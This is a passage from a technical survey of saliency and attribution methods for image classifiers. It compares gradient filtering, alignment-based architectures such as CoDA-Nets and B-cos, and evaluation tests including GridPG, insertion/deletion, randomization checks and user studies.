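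In the FORGrad example with IxG, the unfiltered map is speckled. At a cut-off of 80, it breaks up into larger patches. At 10, the value FORGrad selects, the map emphasizes the parts of the object that matter for recognition, and at 5 it becomes too diffuse to read. This filter is gentler than the blur that worked best on grids. A cut-off of 10 keeps waves that repeat several times across a photograph, whereas a Gaussian blur with K = 129 halves the strength of a wave that repeats only 1.3 times across one grid cell.

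Filtering the gradient and blurring the map are different operations, even at the same strength, because the image enters the formula between them. Consider two neighbouring pixels and a filter that simply averages them:

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 0 | |
| Gradient | 4 | −2 | |
| IxG | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| IxG, then blur the map | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Filter the gradient, then IxG | 1 | 0 | 1 |

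Blurring the map preserves its total, which the receptive-field explanation depends on. Filtering the gradient instead changes the total from 4 to 1, so the map no longer sums to the logit minus the bias term. It does keep the contrast between the two pixels, but that contrast comes from the photograph. A FORGrad map made with IxG can therefore show crisp outlines just because a smooth gradient was multiplied by a sharp image. Such outlines are not evidence that the network used them.

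Lowering the cut-off of FORGrad's filter moves the map from IxG towards Grad-CAM at the input layer. If the filter leaves only the mean gradient of each colour channel, multiplying these means by the pixels and summing over the channels gives the Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU. This map is a greyscale copy of the photograph.

The order also matters for the plain gradient, because its map consists of absolute values. Filtering first lets neighbouring values of +5 and −5 cancel to zero, whereas taking absolute values first turns both into 5, which a later blur cannot cancel. Muzellec and colleagues compared the two orders on a ResNet50 and found that filtering the gradient generally improved faithfulness more than filtering the finished map, but they did not measure localization. The two-pixel example suggests that filtering the finished map could work better on a grid benchmark, where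 keeping the totals is an advantage but keeping the detail is not.

### Changing the network instead

Blurs and filters leave the network unchanged. The alternative is to train a network whose gradients or contributions are less noisy. Rao and colleagues mention penalizing the gradient during training, but note that this requires retraining. Adversarial training, which made gradients mark only the digit on BlockMNIST, and smoother activation functions also require retraining. Those experiments did not use grids of photographs, so we can't infer from them how far GridPG scores would rise.

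For CoDA-Nets, grid results do exist. Böhle and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU network already computes its output as a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image. Nothing in its training encourages those weights to look like the image's relevant parts, so the contributions are noisy. A CoDA-Net consists of units for which a large output requires such a resemblance. For an input vector $x$, a unit computes

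$$\text{DAU}(x) = w(x)^\top x, \qquad w(x) = g(ABx + b)$$

Training determines the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the vector $b$, and the function $g$ rescales the weights $w(x)$ so that their length is at most 1. The output equals the length of $w(x)$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them. It therefore never exceeds the length of $x$, and equals it only if the weights have length 1 and point in the same direction as the input.

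An input of (3, 4) has length 5. Among weights of length 1, (0.6, 0.8) gives the maximum output of 5 because it points the same way as the input. Weights of (1, 0) give 3, and weights of (0.8, −0.6) give 0 because they are at right angles to the input. To produce a high class score, the units in every layer have to compute weights that point in nearly the same direction as their inputs.

Between any two layers, the network acts as a single matrix that depends on the image, so the logit is an exact sum of pixel contributions. The vector $b$ only helps choose the weights and adds nothing to a unit's output, and the networks have no batch normalization, so there is no large leftover constant, unlike with IxG on a ResNet. The contribution map differs from IxG here because the weights change with the input, and a gradient would include that change.

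A black pixel is zero in all three colour channels, so it can't contribute anything. Böhle and colleagues therefore give the network six channels per pixel: the three colour values and one minus each value. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the two vectors have the same length.

The architecture alone isn't sufficient, because once the network classifies most images correctly, the training loss is small and there is little pressure to align the weights further. Dividing the outputs by a constant $T$, the temperature, restores that pressure. Since each output has a fixed upper limit, a larger $T$ lowers the highest logit the network can reach, and the network has to align its weights more closely to reach it. The other remedy is to penalize large entries in the combined matrix. In Böhle and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, maps from a network trained without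 this penalty are hard to interpret, and even a small penalty made them much clearer.

In the plotted localization scores for 3×3 grids, the network's own contribution maps did better than every other method applied to the same network, including IxG, IG, Grad-CAM and occlusion, on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Localization improved with a higher temperature and with a stronger penalty. Raising the temperature from 10 to 1,000 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.2%.

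The CoDA-Net maps again had the highest localization scores when compared with the usual attribution methods on a standard network, a ResNet-56 with 93.4% accuracy. This is a strong result for pixel-level maps, since the comparison included Grad-CAM, but the images are only 32 pixels wide. The two networks may also have been scored on different images, since the benchmark selects those that a network classifies most confidently.

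For larger photographs, the only evidence is examples. A CoDA-Net trained on 100 ImageNet classes reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the best of four ResNet-50s trained the same way. Its maps highlighted similar regions to Grad-CAM's, but also resolved the eyespots on a peacock's feathers, which were too small for Grad-CAM. Böhle and colleagues did not use the full ImageNet dataset because training took too long.

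*Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) addresses the computational demands of CoDA networks in two ways. It introduces a unit that needs less computation because it limits an upper bound on the length of the weights and never computes the weights explicitly. It also combines CoDA layers with a conventional network, and these hybrids scale more easily to ImageNet. A hybrid's output can be explained well from a layer inside the network, but not from the pixels. As when a method is moved to a later layer, the conventional part is the preprocessing and the CoDA layers are the head. The designer chooses where to split the network, and an earlier split gives a finer map. Blurring can improve localization at an early layer, but it loses the resolution that was the reason for choosing that layer. A head built for alignment is an attempt to improve localization while keeping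 that resolution.

B-cos networks, a later design from the same group, similarly encourage weights to align with the input, but use ordinary fixed weights. Each unit multiplies its linear output by a power of the cosine between its weights and its input. In the simplest setting, a unit keeps 90% of its linear output at a cosine of 0.9 and 10% at a cosine of 0.1.

### The loss that trains the last layer

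Localization can also depend on how the final classifier learned its weights. Most ImageNet networks train with softmax cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between logits. The last layer's weights can therefore contain a component that is the same for every class. This component has no effect on predictions, but it appears in every attribution map.

Suppose the four cells of a grid contribute 6, 0, 0 and 0 to the "goldfish" logit, so a correct map scores 1. Now add a shared component that contributes 2 in every cell to every class:

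| | Goldfish cell | Each other cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the shared component | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| With the shared component | 8 | 2 | 0.57 |

The predicted probabilities are the same in both rows, and both maps describe their network correctly. No amount of blurring would recover the difference, because the extra attribution isn't noise. That attribution gives every cell a positive total, which is the unfavourable case described at the start of this section.

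Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It passes each logit through a sigmoid function, which turns 0 into a probability of 50%, and penalizes high logits for absent classes. A shared component of 2 would raise an absent class's probability from 50% to 88%, which would increase the loss, so training drives the logits of absent classes below zero. Photographs without a goldfish then tend to have negative totals for "goldfish", which the localization score ignores once the noise has cancelled.

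*How to Probe* reports that classifiers trained with binary cross-entropy localize better than those trained with softmax cross-entropy, even on top of the same frozen network. This takes much less work than switching to a new architecture, since only the last layer needs retraining.

The training loss also complicates the comparison between CoDA-Nets and the ResNet-56. Böhle and colleagues trained the CoDA-Nets with binary cross-entropy but used a pretrained ResNet-56 from a public collection. If the ResNet-56 was trained with the usual softmax loss, part of the difference in localization may come from the loss rather than the alignment of the weights. This doesn't affect the comparisons within a single CoDA-Net or the effect of temperature, since the loss was the same throughout.

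## Whether grid scores agree with other tests

A grid score measures only which photograph a map highlights. Other tests measure whether the highlighted pixels affect the class score, whether the map depends on the network's weights, whether it falls on an object a person has outlined, and whether it helps people who look at it.

### Removing and restoring pixels

The deletion test removes pixels from a photograph, highest attribution first, and replaces them with a fixed value such as zero. With a good map, the class probability drops early, so the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and call the difference faithfulness, although it is only one way to measure faithfulness.

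For example, suppose a photograph is divided into four equal blocks, and the probability of "goldfish" is 0.8 whenever the fish's block is visible and 0 otherwise. If a map ranks this block first, the probability is 0.8 after every insertion step and 0 after every deletion step, so the map scores 0.8. If the map ranks it last, the probability averages 0.2 during insertion and 0.6 during deletion, so the map scores −0.4.

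Muzellec and colleagues scored a ResNet50 on 1,280 ImageNet images, with and without FORGrad's filter:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | With filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | – |
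| RISE | 0.41 | – |

As on the grids, Grad-CAM beats IxG and IG at the pixels, and reducing the noise narrows the gap. With less noise, IG catches up with Grad-CAM. Some gain is unsurprising because Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximize this same score, though on other images. Most of the evidence for an improvement comes from insertion. Their analysis gave a Bayes factor of 11.3 for insertion but only 1.8 for deletion, where 1 would favour neither hypothesis.

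Guided Backpropagation ties with Grad-CAM, although Rebuffi and colleagues found that its maps for a photograph's most and least likely classes were almost the same. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that doesn't depend on the class can still rank the right pixels first. On a grid of four photographs, such a map would mark all four.

### Why RISE comes first

RISE has the highest score in the table, but at the input pixels it localizes well on only about half of the GridPG grids. One reason for its high score is that RISE resembles the test, since both use the network's scores on partly hidden images. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that this kind of similarity may explain why methods that perturb the image tend to score well.

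The similarity between RISE and the deletion test can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion also hides parts of the image and scored only 0.20. Redundancy may account for the difference. If the network can recognize a goldfish from either its head or its tail, covering just one leaves the probability unchanged, so occlusion credits neither. Some RISE masks hide both parts, and deletion eventually removes both, so RISE and the deletion test can both show the fish's effect on the probability.

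Insertion and deletion depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, while the localization score depends on the pixels' values. RISE averages masks weighted by class probabilities, so even an irrelevant pixel gets a positive value. If a map has a total of 3 in the correct cell and 0 in the other three, its localization score is 1. Adding 1 to each cell's total, spread evenly over its pixels, lowers the score to 4/7 (0.57) but doesn't change the ranking.

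### Scores for random maps

μFidelity is another removal test. It replaces random subsets of pixels with a baseline value and correlates the drop in the class score with the total attribution of each subset. RISE came last on this test, with 0.34, while Grad-CAM scored 0.40 and IG 0.39. Filtering the gradient made almost no difference, and IG's score slipped to 0.38.

To see whether the metrics favour certain kinds of map, Muzellec and colleagues scored 1,000 smooth blobs at random positions and 1,000 maps with the pixels of such blobs scattered over the image:

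| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.316 | 0.127 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blobs | 0.187 | 0.205 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.179 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

Scattering the pixels more than doubled μFidelity without adding any information about the network. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the metric favours high frequencies, which would explain why removing them doesn't improve it. This may happen because the total of a scattered map over a random subset of pixels depends mostly on how many pixels the subset contains. If the subsets vary in size, larger ones will usually have both a higher total and a larger drop in the network's score.

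They see no such bias in the difference between insertion and deletion. The deletion scores alone are less reassuring, because removing randomly scattered pixels lowers the class probability almost as much as removing the pixels with the largest gradients. The network wasn't trained on photographs full of tiny holes, so the class probability can fall because the image is unlike its training data, whichever pixels are missing. This bias works against smooth maps, so it can't explain the gains from filtering.

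### Optimizing insertion and deletion directly

If these scores measured explanation quality, the best explanation would be the map that maximizes them. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce such a map by ranking the pixels for a fixed classifier. For each training image, they keep the top $k$ pixels, with $k$ chosen at random, and replace the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. Training rewards Ra-NEM when the classifier's probability for its original class stays high. They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others.

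| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |

These scores are also insertion minus deletion, but they are much higher than those Muzellec and colleagues report for the same methods on a ResNet50, so scores are only safe to compare within a study. RISE's advantage over IG disappears on the two newer architectures. Ra-NEM scores highest on three networks but lower than RISE and Grad-CAM++ on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM does worse on VGG16 because it predicts a map in one pass, without testing the map against the classifier's output for that image.

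They also found smaller gains from FORGrad, from 0.374 to 0.407 for IG and from 0.294 to 0.308 for the plain gradient. (They label these as ResNet50 results, but the unfiltered values equal their averages over the four networks.)

Ra-NEM's maps give some idea of what earns a high score. For a photograph of a hammer, the map marks the shaft and the outline of the head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the classifier doesn't need most of the hammerhead. A high score therefore means that a few pixels are sufficient for the class, though the classifier may still have used the rest of the hammerhead when given the whole photograph. On a grid, marking the outline would score the same as marking the whole hammer.

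Scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when they were replaced with zeros and 0.261 when they were replaced with a blurred copy of the image. RISE fell from 0.267 to 0.198 and IG from 0.191 to 0.160. The three methods stayed in the same order, which supports the ranking, but Ra-NEM lost 44% of its score and IG only 16%. Part of Ra-NEM's lead may come from the shape of the mask, because a hammer-shaped patch on a black background looks like a hammer whatever pixels it contains. Blurring removes much of that silhouette, but it also leaves more of the original image visible, which would shrink the differences between any methods.

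A single ranking of pixels can be the best at every $k$ only if the best set of $k$ pixels is always part of the best set of $k+1$. Møller and colleagues call this condition "arguably unrealistic" for many real models.

### Randomizing the weights

A map should change if the network's weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the logits down toward the input, and compared each new map with the original. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this check. Guided Backpropagation failed because randomizing the higher layers barely changed its maps. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the check with filtered gradients, and the same methods passed and failed.

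Møller and colleagues measured the average rank correlation between maps from the original and randomized networks on 100 images. A method passes if this correlation is near zero. IG scored between 0.012 and 0.017 on all four networks, so it passes at the pixels, even though its localization there is near chance. Noise would also pass, because two unrelated noisy maps have a correlation near zero.

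Grad-CAM++ scored 0.240 on ResNet50, −0.002 on ConvNeXt and −0.485 on VGG16. Its map kept some of its structure on ResNet50 and was partly reversed on VGG16. These opposite results largely cancel in the average over the three convolutional networks, −0.082, which therefore looks like a pass too.

A correct, well-localized map can fail a randomization test. Suppose the final layer has one channel, with activation 4 on a goldfish and 0 on the blank background. With a class weight of 3, the IxG map is 12 and 0. If randomization changes the weight to 0.5, the map becomes 2 and 0. Both maps are exact, but they have the same shape because only the goldfish position is active. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Randomizing the top of a network leaves the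 activations below it unchanged, and channels with large activations are likely to keep contributing strongly, which limits how much even a good map can change.

A grid avoids part of this problem because all four photographs produce activations, and only the weights can favour one of them. Accordingly, Arias-Duart and colleagues' Focus score fell to about chance when the weights were random.

LRP can fail for a different reason. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that the maps from LRP and most other methods with modified backward rules don't depend on the later layers' parameters, because these methods repeatedly mix relevance through positive weights. Suppose each layer has two channels and passes 60% of a channel's relevance to the matching channel below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts in the first channel, that channel's share is 60% after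 one layer, 52% after two and 50.4% after three. Starting in the second channel gives almost the same result after three layers.

This finding is compatible with LRP's high GridPG scores. A convolution mixes all the channels at once but passes relevance only to nearby positions, so a positive-only rule loses track of which channel the relevance came from much sooner than it loses track of the position. The map can therefore still highlight the right photograph even though its fine detail depends very little on which features the later layers detect.

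*Playing the network backward* treats LRP as a random walk from the logit back to the pixels and measures how much the distribution of paths changes when the weights are randomized. On VGG-16, LRP maps kept a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals after full randomization, even though the paths in both tested versions of the walk had changed about as much as paths differ between two random networks. The change in an image's paths was also a poor predictor of the change in its map, with correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value. An LRP calculation can therefore depend on the weights even when the map doesn't show it, but this doesn't make the map more reliable for a user, who can't see the calculation.

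### Removing and pointing at matched resolution

In one comparison from the same paper, changing the size of the removed pieces reverses the ranking. The comparison runs two tests on 565 ImageNet images. Both replace parts of the image with its mean and record the average logit, so lower is better. One removes individual pixels, about 520 per step, until a fifth of them are gone. The other removes square patches 39 pixels wide until nothing is left.

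| Network and test | Grad-CAM, last convolutional block | IG at the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, individual pixels | 6.15 | 5.83 |
| ResNet-50, patches | 4.34 | 4.95 |
| VGG-16, individual pixels | 12.47 | 11.89 |
| VGG-16, patches | 5.64 | 6.44 |

IG scores higher than Grad-CAM when the test removes individual pixels, but lower when it removes patches. Removing the top pixels of an IG map can leave thousands of separate holes in the image, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form one connected region. Summing each map over patches makes the comparison fairer. The tests also stop at different points, so the size of the removed pieces may not fully explain why the ranking reverses.

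For the pointing game, the paper brings all maps to the same resolution by averaging each one over cells of 16 × 16 pixels. It then checks whether the cell with the highest average lies on the object. This prevents a pixel-level map from missing because of one stray bright pixel, and LIME and KernelSHAP from benefiting from large areas of tied values.

| Method, on a vision transformer | Hit rate at full resolution | After averaging |
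|---|---|---|
| LRP with the γ-rule | 87.3% | 96.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 70.6% | 83.5% |
| IG | 51.3% | 54.3% |
| Plain gradient | 36.1% | 38.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| LIME | 89.7% | 78.6% |

On VGG-16, averaging raised the plain gradient's score from 73.8% to 81.2%. At full resolution, one of the paper's own LRP variants had scored 71.2%, compared with 82.3% for Grad-CAM++, but the difference was no longer significant after averaging.

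A pixel map should therefore be averaged down to the late layer's grid before it is compared with a late-layer map. Enlarging the late-layer map instead makes the arrays the same size but leaves the noise in the pixel map. The averaging should come before negative values are dropped or made positive, so that noise of opposite signs can cancel. Cells 16 pixels wide match the last convolution of VGG-16, but they are finer than the 32-pixel cells of ResNet-50's final layer, so Grad-CAM keeps some of its advantage on ResNet-50. Any gap that remains at equal resolution must have another cause. IG gained only three points on the vision transformer, so resolution was not IG's main problem there.

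Even a test that measures the share of attribution inside an object can give different results from a grid test. *Playing the network backward* takes the absolute values of the attributions and measures the share that falls within the object's outline. Each photograph has one main object, so a map only has to separate that object from the background. On VGG-16, the plain gradient scored 0.522, IG 0.550 and Grad-CAM 0.557. The IG and Grad-CAM scores are nearly the same, although on GridPG IG scores near chance and Grad-CAM scores well. The gap between the two was wider on ResNet-50, where IG scored 0.510 and Grad-CAM 0.664.

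### Usefulness to people

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether such scores predict how much a map helps people judge a classifier's labels. They showed 320 lay people and 11 experts photographs with the classifier's labels and asked whether each label was right. Some participants also saw an attribution map, such as one from Grad-CAM, and others saw the most similar training images. The photographs came from ImageNet and Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breeds, and some had been altered slightly to fool the classifier.

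Attribution maps helped people no more than similar training images did. When the task was to identify dog breeds, people who used the maps together with the classifier did worse than the classifier alone. The usual automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier performed together.

The result for dogs makes sense because, if a classifier confuses a husky with a malamute, the maps for both breeds will probably highlight the dog. Even a perfectly localized map then gives the user little help in choosing between the breeds. The user needs to know which feature influenced the classifier and whether that feature distinguishes them.

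Later studies also found that the benefit depends on the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps help people predict what a classifier will do. The benefit varied widely between tasks on detecting bias, an unfamiliar visual skill and the classifier's failures. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust predictions, including wrong ones, but people couldn't use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

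These studies did not use GridPG, so it remains untested whether a higher grid score makes a map more useful. Localization seems most likely to help when the features the network might be relying on are in different parts of the image, as with a horse and a watermark.

### Where the tests agree and where they clash

On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ at the last convolution beat pixel-level IG on insertion and deletion, patch removal and pointing, much as Grad-CAM does on grids. None of these comparisons ran IG at the last convolution. For ResNet-50, it follows from the algebra that IG with a zero baseline would give nearly the same map there as Grad-CAM, and so nearly the same scores. On that network, the other tests are therefore evidence for using a late layer rather than for Grad-CAM's formula.

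The clashes have several causes, and some of them overlap:

| Clash | Most likely cause | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| IG beats Grad-CAM when individual pixels are removed and loses when patches are | Resolution, and images full of holes | Reduce both maps to the same grid before removing anything |
| Randomly scattered pixels do almost as well as the gradient on deletion | Images unlike the training data | Score random maps of the same texture alongside each method |
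| Guided Backpropagation ties with Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion but barely responds to the class | Different questions: finding the object or finding the class | Run insertion and deletion on photographs with two classes |
| RISE leads on insertion and deletion but is unreliable on GridPG | Ranks versus totals, and its likeness to the test | Subtract a constant from the map before scoring it on a grid |
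| IG passes weight randomization but localizes near chance | Different questions: dependence on the weights or location | Measure how far the grid score falls when the weights are random |
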